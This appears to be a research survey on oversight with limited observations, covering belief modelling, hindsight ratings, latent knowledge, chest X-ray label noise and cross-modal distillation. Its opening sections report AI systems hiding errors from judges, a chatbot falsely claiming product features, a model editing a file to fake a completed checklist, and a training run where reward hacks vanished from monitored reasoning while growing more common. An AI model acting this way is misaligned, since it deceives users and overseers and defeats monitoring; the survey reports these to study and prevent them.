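*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces probabilities over whole trajectories with beliefs about a limited number of features. Each feature has a strength and a value, and the return is the sum of strength times value. The judge's rating uses the same values, but with the strengths the judge believes the features have. For example, if the judge thinks a hovering robot hand has grasped the ball, the system should credit the judge's approval to grasping instead of hovering.

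The CUDA example uses two features, "CUDA works" and "a failure was hidden". Suppose the judge gives numerical ratings, and an attempt with neither feature gets 0. After reading a success message, the judge is sure that CUDA works and rates the attempt 10, so that feature has a value of 10. When the log is silent, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden and rates the attempt −3, so a hidden failure has a value of −6. Training can then give −6 to the attempts that really hid a failure, so the agent scores higher if it leaves its errors visible.

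The features remove the ambiguity because they treat all successful installations alike, whatever happened to the error messages. That suits this judge, but a judge who objected to discarding error messages even when nothing went wrong would require a third feature, and the ratings might not be enough to determine its value.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings determine the returns. This holds if the judge's beliefs about the available observations together cover every combination of features that can occur. If the judge never suspected a hidden failure, the second feature's strength would be zero for every log, so that feature's value would remain unknown.

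Nobody has a list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré also prove that a different model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of returns and ratings that the true model allows. The second condition holds if a linear map translates the model's features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They propose building such models from large pretrained models, whose internal activations researchers can already map to features that people understand. The work is theoretical and doesn't test this proposal experimentally.

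### Rating after the consequences

A system can delay the judgment until the judge knows what happened, instead of modelling the judge's guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the conversation as soon as it ends has to predict whether the product will be suitable, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the judge sees a simulated outcome before rating, such as whether the television the shopper bought has the required resolution.

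The outcome comes from a world model, which predicts what will happen next. Its predictions do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. The researchers argue that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes.

The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, using a language model as both judge and world model. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true utility fell. One chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Utility was −1 for a product that did not meet the customer's requirement and 0 for no purchase. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

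| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so their immediate ratings would not have shown which one gave better advice.

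For the CUDA agent, the equivalent would be to run a program that needs CUDA before asking for a rating, which would expose a hidden failure. A simulated run would expose it only if the simulator knew the real state of the computer. If the simulator assumed that a log without errors meant success, the agent would still benefit from hiding errors, even though it could not influence the simulator. Some consequences also take a long time to appear, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

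### Asking the agent what it knows

The CUDA agent sees the full state of the computer, so in principle the judge could ask it whether the installation failed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) poses the general problem of getting a model to report the information it has when nobody can check the answer.

Training the model to answer questions is difficult for the same reason as training it to install software. People can label an answer as true or false only when they can find out what happened. A model that reports the real state of the computer gives the right answers in those cases, but so does a model that predicts what a person reading the log would believe. The two models differ only in cases such as when the log hides an error, where the training data contain no reliable labels. The real state may also involve concepts that people don't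 have, in which case even an honest answer needs translating.

In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved, and Lang and Forré still treated as open in 2025 the broader question of how to supervise systems more capable than their judges.

### Evidence from language models

Lang and Forré mention an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) that resembles the CUDA example. In it, a language model edited a file without its simulated judge's knowledge, which made the judge believe the model had completed a checklist.

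In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for similar effects with human judges. The judges could see everything relevant but had only three minutes to check an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word pieces), or ten minutes to check a program. The programming reward, however, could miss errors, because a program earned it by passing only the two simplest of about 34 tests. This was meant to simulate the judges, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves.

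After RLHF, judges' approval rate rose by 14 percentage points for programs and 6 to 9 points for answers, but correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted also rose, by 18 points for programs and 24 for answers. Wen and colleagues then tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did no better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

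These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

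More recently, Google analysed a run where training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The reasoning is like the log, and mentioning a shortcut in it is like leaving an error visible.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks also became 26% more common, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

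In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, presumably from whatever graded the model, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning there would have thought hacking was decreasing while it was becoming more common.

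## X-ray models trained on labels taken from written reports

Radiology reports also leave things out, though not to hide them. A radiologist writes a chest X-ray report for the doctor who ordered the image. The Findings section describes the image, and a shorter Impression summarizes what matters for the patient's care. Hospitals hold hundreds of thousands of these reports. Researchers can use software to extract labels from them and train an image model on those labels, which costs far less than paying radiologists to label every image.

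The public dataset CheXpert, which Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) describe in *VisualCheXbert*, contains 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A rule-based program reads each report's Impression and marks 14 conditions as positive, negative, uncertain, or blank if the text doesn't mention them. Blanks usually count as negatives. MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 X-rays from another hospital, has labels from the same program. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists label quality among the most significant problems with such datasets. A label usually covers a whole study, which may include several images, so an image can carry a label for something that only another image shows.

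The radiologist had the image, the patient's history and often earlier X-rays, and chose what to write down, whereas the image model receives only the pixels.

### Labelling the image or the report

Jain and colleagues measured how much this matters on 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labelled each image without seeing the report or the patient's history, and their majority vote became the image label. One radiologist labelled the Impressions without seeing the images.

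Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases in which they agree and p_e is the share expected if they were unrelated. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive reports whose image is also positive) and recall (the share of positive images whose report is also positive). The researchers counted uncertain reports first as disagreeing with the image and then as agreeing, which gives a range for each measure. Over the eight labels with at least 50 positive images, the average kappa was 0.312 to 0.430 and the average F1 was 0.470 to 0.561.

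| Label | Kappa | Positive only on the image | Positive only in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices (tubes, pacemakers) | 0.737 | 53 | 13 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.511 to 0.613 | 11 | 65 |
| Lung opacity (any abnormally white area) | 0.401 to 0.405 | 100 | 50 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.335 to 0.492 | 26 | 49 |
| No finding | 0.292 | 38 | 40 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.290 to 0.344 | 101 | 15 |
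| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | −0.014 to 0.457 | 75 | 31 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (wide outline of the heart and central chest) | −0.053 to 0.097 | 223 | 5 |

The counts treat uncertain reports as agreeing with the image. Even so, the report and image labels for enlarged cardiomediastinum agreed in only 272 of 500 studies (54%). Unrelated labels with the same totals would have agreed in 49% by chance. Support devices had the highest F1, at 0.863, and enlarged cardiomediastinum had the lowest, at 0.089 to 0.208.

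### Why the labels disagree

A radiologist with access to the images, the full reports and both sets of labels reviewed the disagreements. One report's Impression mentioned "decreased pulmonary edema", so its writer must have known about an earlier X-ray or report. The report label for edema was positive, but the image readers, who had nothing to compare the image with, marked it negative. Phrases like "trace residual" were also common in cases where only the report label was positive for pleural effusion.

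Radiologists also omit findings that don't matter to the doctor. The report on one intensive care X-ray left out an enlarged heart because it wasn't relevant to that kind of patient. Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and radiologists may mention an enlarged heart only when something important has changed. Of the 151 enlarged hearts that readers found in the images, 101 had a negative label from the report.

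In another study, the radiologist did record an enlarged heart, but only under Findings. The person labelling the report saw only the Impression and marked the condition negative.

Labelling rules caused further disagreements. Report readers had to mark only the most specific condition, so a report positive for cardiomegaly left the broader label, enlarged cardiomediastinum, blank. Image readers marked each condition separately. Jain and colleagues suggest that this explains the 223 disagreements on enlarged cardiomediastinum, but it can explain at most 65 of them, because by their counts no more than 65 reports were positive for cardiomegaly. Many of the others probably arose because the report didn't mention an enlarged heart, which leaves both labels negative.

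Some disagreements were noise. One report described a "possible small right pleural effusion" that turned out to be borderline, and another missed an effusion.

The labelling rule and the use of the Impression alone are instructions, so researchers could remove their effects by filling in the broader labels automatically and using the whole report. The missing history and the omitted findings come from the change of view. Different instructions would not let the report reader recover an enlarged heart that the radiologist never mentioned, or let the image readers see last week's X-ray.

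In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) compared one group of radiologists' labels for the images in 1,000 chest X-ray studies with another group's labels for the reports. They found that omission was the main cause of disagreement.

| Label | Positive images | Positive reports | Positive images with a positive report | Positive reports with a positive image |
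|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 67% | 72% |
| Cardiomegaly | 121 | 37 | 11% | 35% |
| Consolidation | 143 | 257 | 63% | 36% |
| Foreign body or medical device | 186 | 81 | 43% | 98% |

In 239 studies, the report was normal but the image was abnormal, and in 194 it was the other way round. Most often, the radiologist had left out things that required no action, such as catheters, unchanged findings or age-related wear of the spine. Medical devices had the best agreement of any category in Jain's study but were missing from more than half of the reports here, so one hospital's figures may not apply to another.

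In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, labels from reports agreed 98% of the time with the consensus of three radiologists who read the images to decide whether each X-ray was normal, compared with 57% in the study by Olatunji and colleagues. Individual readers of those images agreed with each other about 95% of the time, which suggests that few images were borderline.

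In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists each labelled the images and, separately, the full reports of 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals. For the four most common conditions, they agreed closely about the reports, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.94. They agreed much less about the images, with kappas from 0.67 for pleural effusion down to 0.15 for atelectasis. Some of the mismatch between images and reports would therefore exist even if everyone looked at the same image.

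For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the kappa between the two report readers was 0.94, but the kappa between report and image labels was about 0.22. Noise in reading the reports therefore cannot explain the disagreement between report and image labels. A senior radiologist who reviewed the disagreements attributed many of them to the image readers' lack of clinical history. For example, an image reader who doesn't know whether a patient has an infection may choose the broader label, lung opacity.

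Fytas and colleagues also labelled the Findings and Impression sections of the reports separately in 735 MIMIC-CXR studies. The average kappa between the two sets of labels was just 0.31, although the same radiologist wrote both sections about the same X-ray.

### What the image model learns

An image model trained on report labels learns to predict the average label among images it cannot tell apart. Only a third of the 151 enlarged hearts in Jain's study had a positive or uncertain report label. If the model could not tell these images apart, but could tell them from all others, its best output for each would be about 0.33. A cutoff of 0.5 would then classify them all as negative.

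The omissions are also related to features visible in the image. Intensive care patients often have visible tubes and wires, so a model could learn to assign a lower probability to an enlarged heart when these are present. Jain and colleagues found a related pattern for atelectasis. When a report was positive for atelectasis, the odds that the image showed support devices were 0.28 times as high, possibly because radiologists have more urgent things to report in intensive care.

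The choice of labels also affects which model appears best. Fytas and colleagues tested many image models, most of them trained on report labels. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first against report labels fell to ninth against image labels. The best model for consolidation by image labels ranked thirteenth by report labels. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against image labels and 0.71 against report labels, as one would expect if report labels depend partly on history that the models never receive.

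Fytas and colleagues do not treat either source of labels as generally better. Image labels test whether a model finds what is visible, while report labels test whether it agrees with a radiologist who knew the patient's history. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient's edema is improving may care more about agreement with the radiologist, but a model given only one image lacks some of the information it would need.

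### Predicting the image label from the report

Jain and colleagues tried to fix the labels by training a language model, VisualCheXbert, to read a report and predict what someone looking at the image would mark. They didn't have enough image labels from radiologists, so they used labels from an image model instead.

They first trained the image model on CheXpert, then used it to estimate the probability of each condition in every MIMIC-CXR image. Next, they trained the language model to predict these probabilities from the matching Impressions. They used logistic regression to convert the language model's 14 outputs into a yes or no for each condition. They fitted the regression to the radiologists' image labels for the 500 test studies, leaving out each study when predicting its labels.

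They also tried a simpler fix, applying logistic regression directly to the rule-based program's labels. The table gives F1 scores against the image labels.

| Label | Rule-based program | Program with regression | VisualCheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| No finding | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Lung opacity | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
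| Atelectasis | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Support devices | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Edema | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

VisualCheXbert's average F1 was 0.14 higher than the program's and 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of the radiologist who labelled the reports, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. The simpler regression achieved most of the gain over the program, so much of the improvement comes from learning how report labels usually correspond to X-ray labels. For example, if a report is positive for cardiomegaly, the broader label should be positive too. There was almost no gain for edema and pleural effusion, where earlier X-rays had caused many of the disagreements.

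The image model had learned from labels that the program extracted from reports. It can still help because its only input is pixels, so it cannot reproduce the part of a label that depends on the patient's history. But it can reproduce radiologists' habitual omissions. The final regression can correct some of these because it uses real image labels. When the researchers replaced the regression with simple cutoffs, the average F1 fell to 0.61. They suggest that VisualCheXbert's labels could train better image models, but they did not test this.

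Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, use language models to clean up the labels in a large chest CT dataset. This can correct labels that came from misreading a report, but it can't recover findings that the radiologist left out.

### Comparisons with X-rays that don't exist

Some models generate whole reports, having learned to predict each word of a radiologist's report from the X-ray. If the radiologist wrote that the heart was "unchanged", training rewards the model for writing the same, even if it was given no earlier image to compare. The word "unchanged" is a definite claim, whereas a classifier can express doubt with a probability such as 0.33.

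In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found that 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports contained at least one of 18 keywords that can refer to an earlier examination, such as "stable" or "previous". This figure somewhat overstates how often reports refer to earlier examinations, because some matches, such as "degenerative changes", describe the current image. But report generators copied these references. One that had received no earlier image wrote that the outlines of the heart and central chest were "stable".

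Ramesh and colleagues trained a language model to delete references to earlier exams from the training reports, which reduced the number of keywords indicating such references from 259,376 to 82,074. Deletion works for a phrase like "no interval change", but "heart size is stable" also contains information about the heart. Replacing it with a description requires knowing whether the stable size is normal. The deletion model sometimes left only a fragment with no description, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours".

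A report generator retrained on the edited reports scored slightly higher on three measures of similarity to the correct report. Its best BERTScore, one of the three, rose from 0.229 to 0.235. But references to earlier examinations had also been removed from the test reports, so some of the gain may reflect a closer match in wording.

The drawback of deletion was clearer in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), where 43.0% of generated reports referred to earlier reports that the model had never seen. Removing every training sentence with such a reference cut the references in generated reports by 99.8%, but it also lowered the model's F1 for medical conditions by 4.0%. Some of the deleted sentences presumably contained findings that were visible in the image.

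Rewriting can preserve more of this information. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to remove comparisons but keep the current findings. The training data in *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Model Encoders for Image-Text Retrieval* (2025) includes 169,491 reports edited to omit earlier examinations. Rewriting still can't recover the size of a heart described only as "stable".

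### Giving the model the earlier X-rays

Another approach is to give the learner information the radiologist had, such as the patient's earlier examinations. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 67% of MIMIC-CXR patients had several examinations. Some models receive the earlier images, others the earlier reports, and many receive both. Most use only the previous examination, although radiologists sometimes compare an X-ray with several earlier ones.

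Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, built a dataset that includes earlier studies, side views, the reason for the examination and the imaging technique. They trained two versions of the model MedGemma-4B, one with this context and one without it. They tested both on single images and counted the reports that contained words such as "new", "stable" or "worsened".

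| Section | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The model trained with context had seen examples with and without earlier studies, so it could learn to make comparisons only when it had an earlier study. About a quarter of its Impressions still contained one of the words. Some of these probably aren't comparisons, since "increased opacity" can describe a single image. The training data may also contribute, because the report on a patient's first study in a dataset may refer to an earlier X-ray that the dataset lacks.

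When the model had context in both training and testing, its F1 for medical findings rose from 40.2 to 43.4 for the Findings section and from 52.7 to 57.1 for the Impression. Only 0.3 and 1.2 points of these gains came from the earlier studies and notes about them, which the researchers added last. Providing context only in training or only in testing made little difference to these scores.

Several 2026 systems also use earlier X-rays. The prompt in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes an earlier image and its findings only if the patient has them. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of its report-drafting model that interprets each study separately before comparing them. This is meant to catch subtle changes, such as a newly visible fracture, that the model can miss when it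 examines both studies together. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tests whether the model can tell if each of five conditions has improved, stayed stable or worsened between two X-rays.

Earlier images don't remove the effects of reporting habits, and these habits also influence how researchers score generated reports. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite radiologists' reports in different styles without changing their medical meaning. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewritten reports would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals. Yet when the researchers shortened the descriptions of normal findings, the report generator CheXOne rose from third to first among nine models on one common measure.

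Radiologists can instead compare the reports with the images. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*. They tested MAIRA-X, a model trained on 2.4 million Mayo Clinic studies that receives earlier examinations as input. Three radiologists reviewed the original and generated reports for each of 561 studies and were told to ignore style. They found critical errors in 4.6% of generated reports and 3.0% of originals. After three senior radiologists reviewed these errors, the figures fell to 3.1% and 1.2%. Findings were missing from 12.7% of generated reports and 8.0% of originals.

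More than 80% of the errors and omissions were noticed by only one of the three reviewers. About 15% of the original reports contained at least one error, and MAIRA-X was trained on reports like these.

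## Depth and sound models taught by image models

VisualCheXbert learned to label reports by predicting what an image model had output for the matching X-rays. This is cross-modal distillation, in which the teacher and student models receive different kinds of input, or modalities. The technique is useful when one modality has many labels and the other has few. In 2015, for example, ImageNet contained over a million labelled colour images, while most labelled sets of depth images, which record the distance to each point, contained a few thousand.

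### The procedure and the loss

1. Train the teacher on the modality with many labels, such as colour photographs.
2. Collect pairs of recordings that show the same scene at the same time, such as a colour image and a depth image. The pairs need no labels.
3. Give the teacher its half of each pair and save its output.
4. Give the student the other half and train it to produce the same output.

After training, the student works without the teacher. It can match either the teacher's final probabilities or its features, meaning the numbers that the network's internal layers compute along the way. (A student that imitates a teacher's actions, such as steering, has the added problem that its errors change what it sees next.)

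If the pairs also have true labels, the student can learn from both. The usual loss, as Xie and colleagues write it, is

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p) + λ · T² · KL(q_T ‖ p_T),

where y is the true label, p the student's probabilities and q the teacher's. The cross-entropy, CE, is −log of the probability that the student gives to the true label, so this term pushes the student towards the right answer. The KL divergence is the sum of q · log(q/p) over all classes. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so this term pushes the student towards the teacher. The weight λ sets the balance, and at λ = 1 the true labels have no effect.

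Both networks divide their raw scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, and a higher T makes the probabilities flatter. If the teacher gives 90% to dog, 9% to wolf and 1% to cat, then T = 2 changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%. The student then learns more from the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

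### From colour images to depth and motion

Gupta, Hoffman and Malik (2015), in *Cross Modal Distillation for Supervision Transfer*, matched features. Their teacher was a network trained on ImageNet. Their pairs were 10,000 unlabelled frames from videos of rooms, filmed with a Microsoft Kinect, which records both colour and depth. They minimised the sum, over all pairs, of

‖t(ψ(depth image)) − φ(colour image)‖²,

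where φ gives the teacher's features, ψ gives the student's, and t is a small trainable layer that converts the student's features to the teacher's format.

They then trained the student on the small set of labelled depth images to find 19 kinds of object. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. With depth images alone, the student scored 41.7, compared with 34.2 for a network of the same design that started from a colour network's weights.

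The student's score on a validation set was 24.4 when it was trained to match an early layer, about 30 for middle layers, and 27.7 for the last layer before the output. Early layers respond to details specific to one modality. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lower score at the last layer to a shortage of paired data. Replacing the teacher with a more accurate network raised the student's score from 30.5 to 33.6.

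In another experiment, the student used no labelled depth images. The researchers trained an object detector on colour photographs, trained a depth network to reproduce the detector's middle-layer features, and attached the detector's remaining layers to it. On seven kinds of object, the combined network scored 30.4 on depth images, close to the original detector's 33.0 on colour images. A network trained on labelled depth images scored 45.0, so the student had acquired most of the colour detector's ability but remained well short of what depth images allow.

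The method also worked for optical flow images, which record how each point moves between video frames. It raised the action detection score from 31.7 to 35.7, compared with 38.4 from pretraining on labelled videos.

### From images to sound

In *SoundNet*, Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba (2016) matched probabilities instead. They downloaded two million Flickr videos containing over a year of sound. One image network gave probabilities for the objects in the frames, and another gave probabilities for the type of scene. They trained a sound network to predict these probabilities from the soundtrack, using only the KL term.

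Image networks have no category for sounds such as sneezing, so the researchers discarded the sound network's output layer and trained a simple classifier on its features, using a small number of labelled recordings. The classifier was right 74.2% of the time on a test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, compared with 64.5% for the previous best and 81.3% for people.

The videos helped mainly by making a larger network trainable. An eight-layer network scored 51.1% when trained only on the labelled sounds and 72.9% with the videos, but a five-layer network improved only from 65.0% to 66.1%.

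Much of what the image models detected was presumably inaudible. When Aytar and colleagues sorted new videos into 44 categories, accuracy was 32.4% with the sound features and 49.4% with the image features.

### Why a label can cross

A teacher's output describes the scene, so it can label any other recording of that scene at that moment, even one that people can't interpret. In *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) attached a camera to a radio sensor and trained a network to find 14 points on the body, such as elbows and knees, from radio reflections. The labels came from an image network that found these points in the matching video frames, because people can't mark them on a map of radio reflections.

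The two recordings were synchronised to within 7 milliseconds on average. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves about 1 centimetre in that time, so the timing error shifts the labels by much less than the radio's depth resolution of about 10 centimetres.

In scenes that the camera could see, the radio network had an average precision of 62.4, compared with 68.8 for its teacher. It scored 58.1 on people behind walls, whom the teacher could not detect. It had never trained on such scenes, but the signal passes through walls, so the reflections were presumably similar enough to those in its training data. Zhao and colleagues used eight more cameras to establish the correct positions for this test.

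Pairing the recordings makes the teacher's label true of the scene, but the student's recording may still contain no evidence for it. If a violinist plays just outside the camera's frame, an audio-based teacher will output "violin" for a video that shows no violin.

### When a more accurate teacher doesn't help

Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, use a similar example to explain why distillation sometimes fails. They call the features that determine the label "decisive" and define γ as the fraction of decisive features present in both modalities. They hypothesize that students do better when γ is higher in the features their teacher uses. A teacher that becomes more accurate by using features the student can't detect gives the student no extra help.

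The researchers compared teachers that had only the student's modality with teachers that also had a second one. One student identified digits from sound. The other assigned every pixel in a colour image of a room to a class and was scored on how much its predicted regions overlapped the true ones.

| Student | Teacher's input | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from sound | No teacher | | 68.4% |
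| Digits from sound | Sound | 84.6% | 70.1% |
| Digits from sound | Sound and images | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Rooms from colour images | No teacher | | 46.4% |
| Rooms from colour images | Colour | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Rooms from colour images | Colour and depth | 51.0% | 47.8% |

The better teachers had slightly worse students, but for digits the gap is smaller than the typical variation between runs. With a different network design for the rooms, the colour-and-depth teacher had the better student by half a point. The results are good evidence that the teachers' extra accuracy did not carry over to the students, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

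Xue and colleagues set γ directly in a synthetic experiment. Each example was a list of random numbers, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum of the decisive numbers was positive. The teacher and student each received some of the decisive numbers, mixed with irrelevant ones, and trained on 200 examples. Distillation did not help when they had no decisive numbers in common, but it raised the student's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when they had all of them in common, although the teacher was about equally accurate in both cases.

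With γ originally at 0.5, restricting the teacher to the shared decisive numbers lowered its accuracy from 89.6% to 73.4% but raised the student's from 67.9% to 70.3%. With unlimited data, the teacher's extra features would average out, but with 200 examples they probably act as noise in the student's targets.

Nobody can list the shared features in real recordings, so Xue and colleagues estimated them. They trained one network per modality to match both the true labels and the other network. They then shuffled one feature at a time among the examples. If this greatly reduced the agreement between the networks, they counted the feature as shared. Finally, they set some of the teacher's features to zero before distillation.

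| Teacher and student | No features removed | Least shared removed | Random ones removed | Most shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, sound to images | 77.2 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| Events, sound to video | 38.8 | 39.8 | 36.0 | 28.7 |
| Events, video to sound | 58.9 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 31.3 |

Removing the most shared features presumably ruined the teacher too, so the large drops are weak evidence for the hypothesis. The gains from removing the least shared features are better evidence, but they are only about one point.

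A test with film genres compared two teachers of roughly equal quality. Both received posters and text, but one had been trained to rely mostly on the posters. The poster-reliant teacher had an F1 score of 62.0, and the ordinary one had 61.0. A student that received only text scored 61.8 when taught by the poster-reliant teacher and 65.1 when taught by the ordinary one.

Xue and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear classifiers, which they call "primitive". It gives a limit on how far the student's outputs can differ from the teacher's on the training data, and this limit falls as γ rises. The theorem does not cover accuracy on new data.

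### Disagreement about the wrong answers

In *Non-target Divergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) object that distillation can fail even when both recordings, such as a colour image and a depth image taken from the same position, cover exactly the same scene. They also object that Xue and colleagues give no mathematical definition of a shared decisive feature usable for finding one in practice.

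Their own explanation concerns the probabilities that the teacher and student give to wrong answers, or non-target classes. The KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(correct class against the rest) + (1 − q_c) · KL(among the wrong classes),

where q_c is the teacher's probability for the correct class. Suppose a pixel shows a road. The teacher gives 80% to road, 15% to pavement and 5% to grass, while the student gives 80%, 5% and 15%. They agree completely about the road, so the entire divergence of 0.11 comes from the wrong classes. The hypothesis is that the smaller the divergence among the wrong classes, the better the student performs.

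Chen and colleagues tested this on five datasets. When they gave more weight to the wrong-class part of the loss, accuracy fell if the modalities were very different. Giving more weight to the correct-class part had little effect. They also tried removing the teacher features that contributed most to the wrong-class divergence. On the plain and blended digits that Xie and colleagues also used, the student scored 69.1% with no teacher and 68.5% with ordinary distillation. The best result after removing a quarter of the features was 75.8%, but removing a quarter at random gave 75.4% with the same loss, so most of the gain didn't come from choosing the right features. The choice mattered more when they removed half, where selected removal gave 76.4% and random removal gave 73.2%.

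They also argue that a teacher from another modality can never do better than one from the student's own if the two networks have equal capacity and the two modalities allow equal accuracy. A student can in principle match a same-modality teacher perfectly, while differences between modalities leave some error. The derivation compares only upper limits on the errors, so it makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it.

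### A condition based on mutual information

The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The criterion that Xie and colleagues proposed in October 2025 is that distillation helps if

I(H₁; H₂) > I(H₂; Y),

where H₁ and H₂ are the internal representations of the teacher and student, and Y is the label. Unlike γ, both sides can be estimated from trained networks.

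Besides the blurred digits, Xie and colleagues tested the criterion on sentiment in video clips and on cancer data. For sentiment, a teacher given the words raised accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4% for a student given the images, and from 59.4% to 61.7% for a student given the sound. Both teacher-student pairs met the condition.

In the cancer tests, the teacher received measurements of gene activity, and the student had to identify the cancer's subtype from the number of copies of each gene. The researchers added noise to the teacher's input in steps, for three groups of cancers. In all 15 settings, distillation helped when the condition held and hurt when it didn't. In breast cancer, for example, the student's F1 was 0.456 without a teacher, 0.504 when the teacher's input had no added noise and 0.428 when it had 60% noise. But noise also makes the teacher less accurate, so these tests have the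 same weakness as those with blurred digits.

### Where the three accounts conflict

None of the accounts treats the teacher's accuracy as a reliable guide, and all of them predict that transfer works better when the modalities have more in common. They differ on what the modalities must share. Xue and colleagues count only shared features that help determine the label, whereas mutual information includes everything the two representations share. In the sentiment data, Xie and colleagues estimated the mutual information between words and images at 1.35 nats. A label with two values can carry at most 0.69 nats, so at least 0.66 nats, nearly half of the total, is unrelated to sentiment. Two modalities could therefore meet the mutual information condition because they share irrelevant details.

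Xie and colleagues also compare the student with one that had no teacher, while Chen and colleagues base their argument on a comparison with a student taught in its own modality. A distilled student can beat the first baseline but not the second, as happened with the digits and rooms in the study by Xue and colleagues.

The claim about wrong answers conflicts with results in Huo's *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025). Huo trained networks to recognise events from sound, with an image network as the teacher, and applied the two parts of the loss separately.

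| What the sound student learned from the image teacher | AVE dataset | VGGSound dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| All probabilities | 46.6% | 56.3% |
| Correct-class part only | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| Wrong-class part only | 50.1% | 57.5% |
| Wrong-class part, filtered examples | 51.0% | 58.3% |
| Huo's full method | 54.9% | 61.9% |

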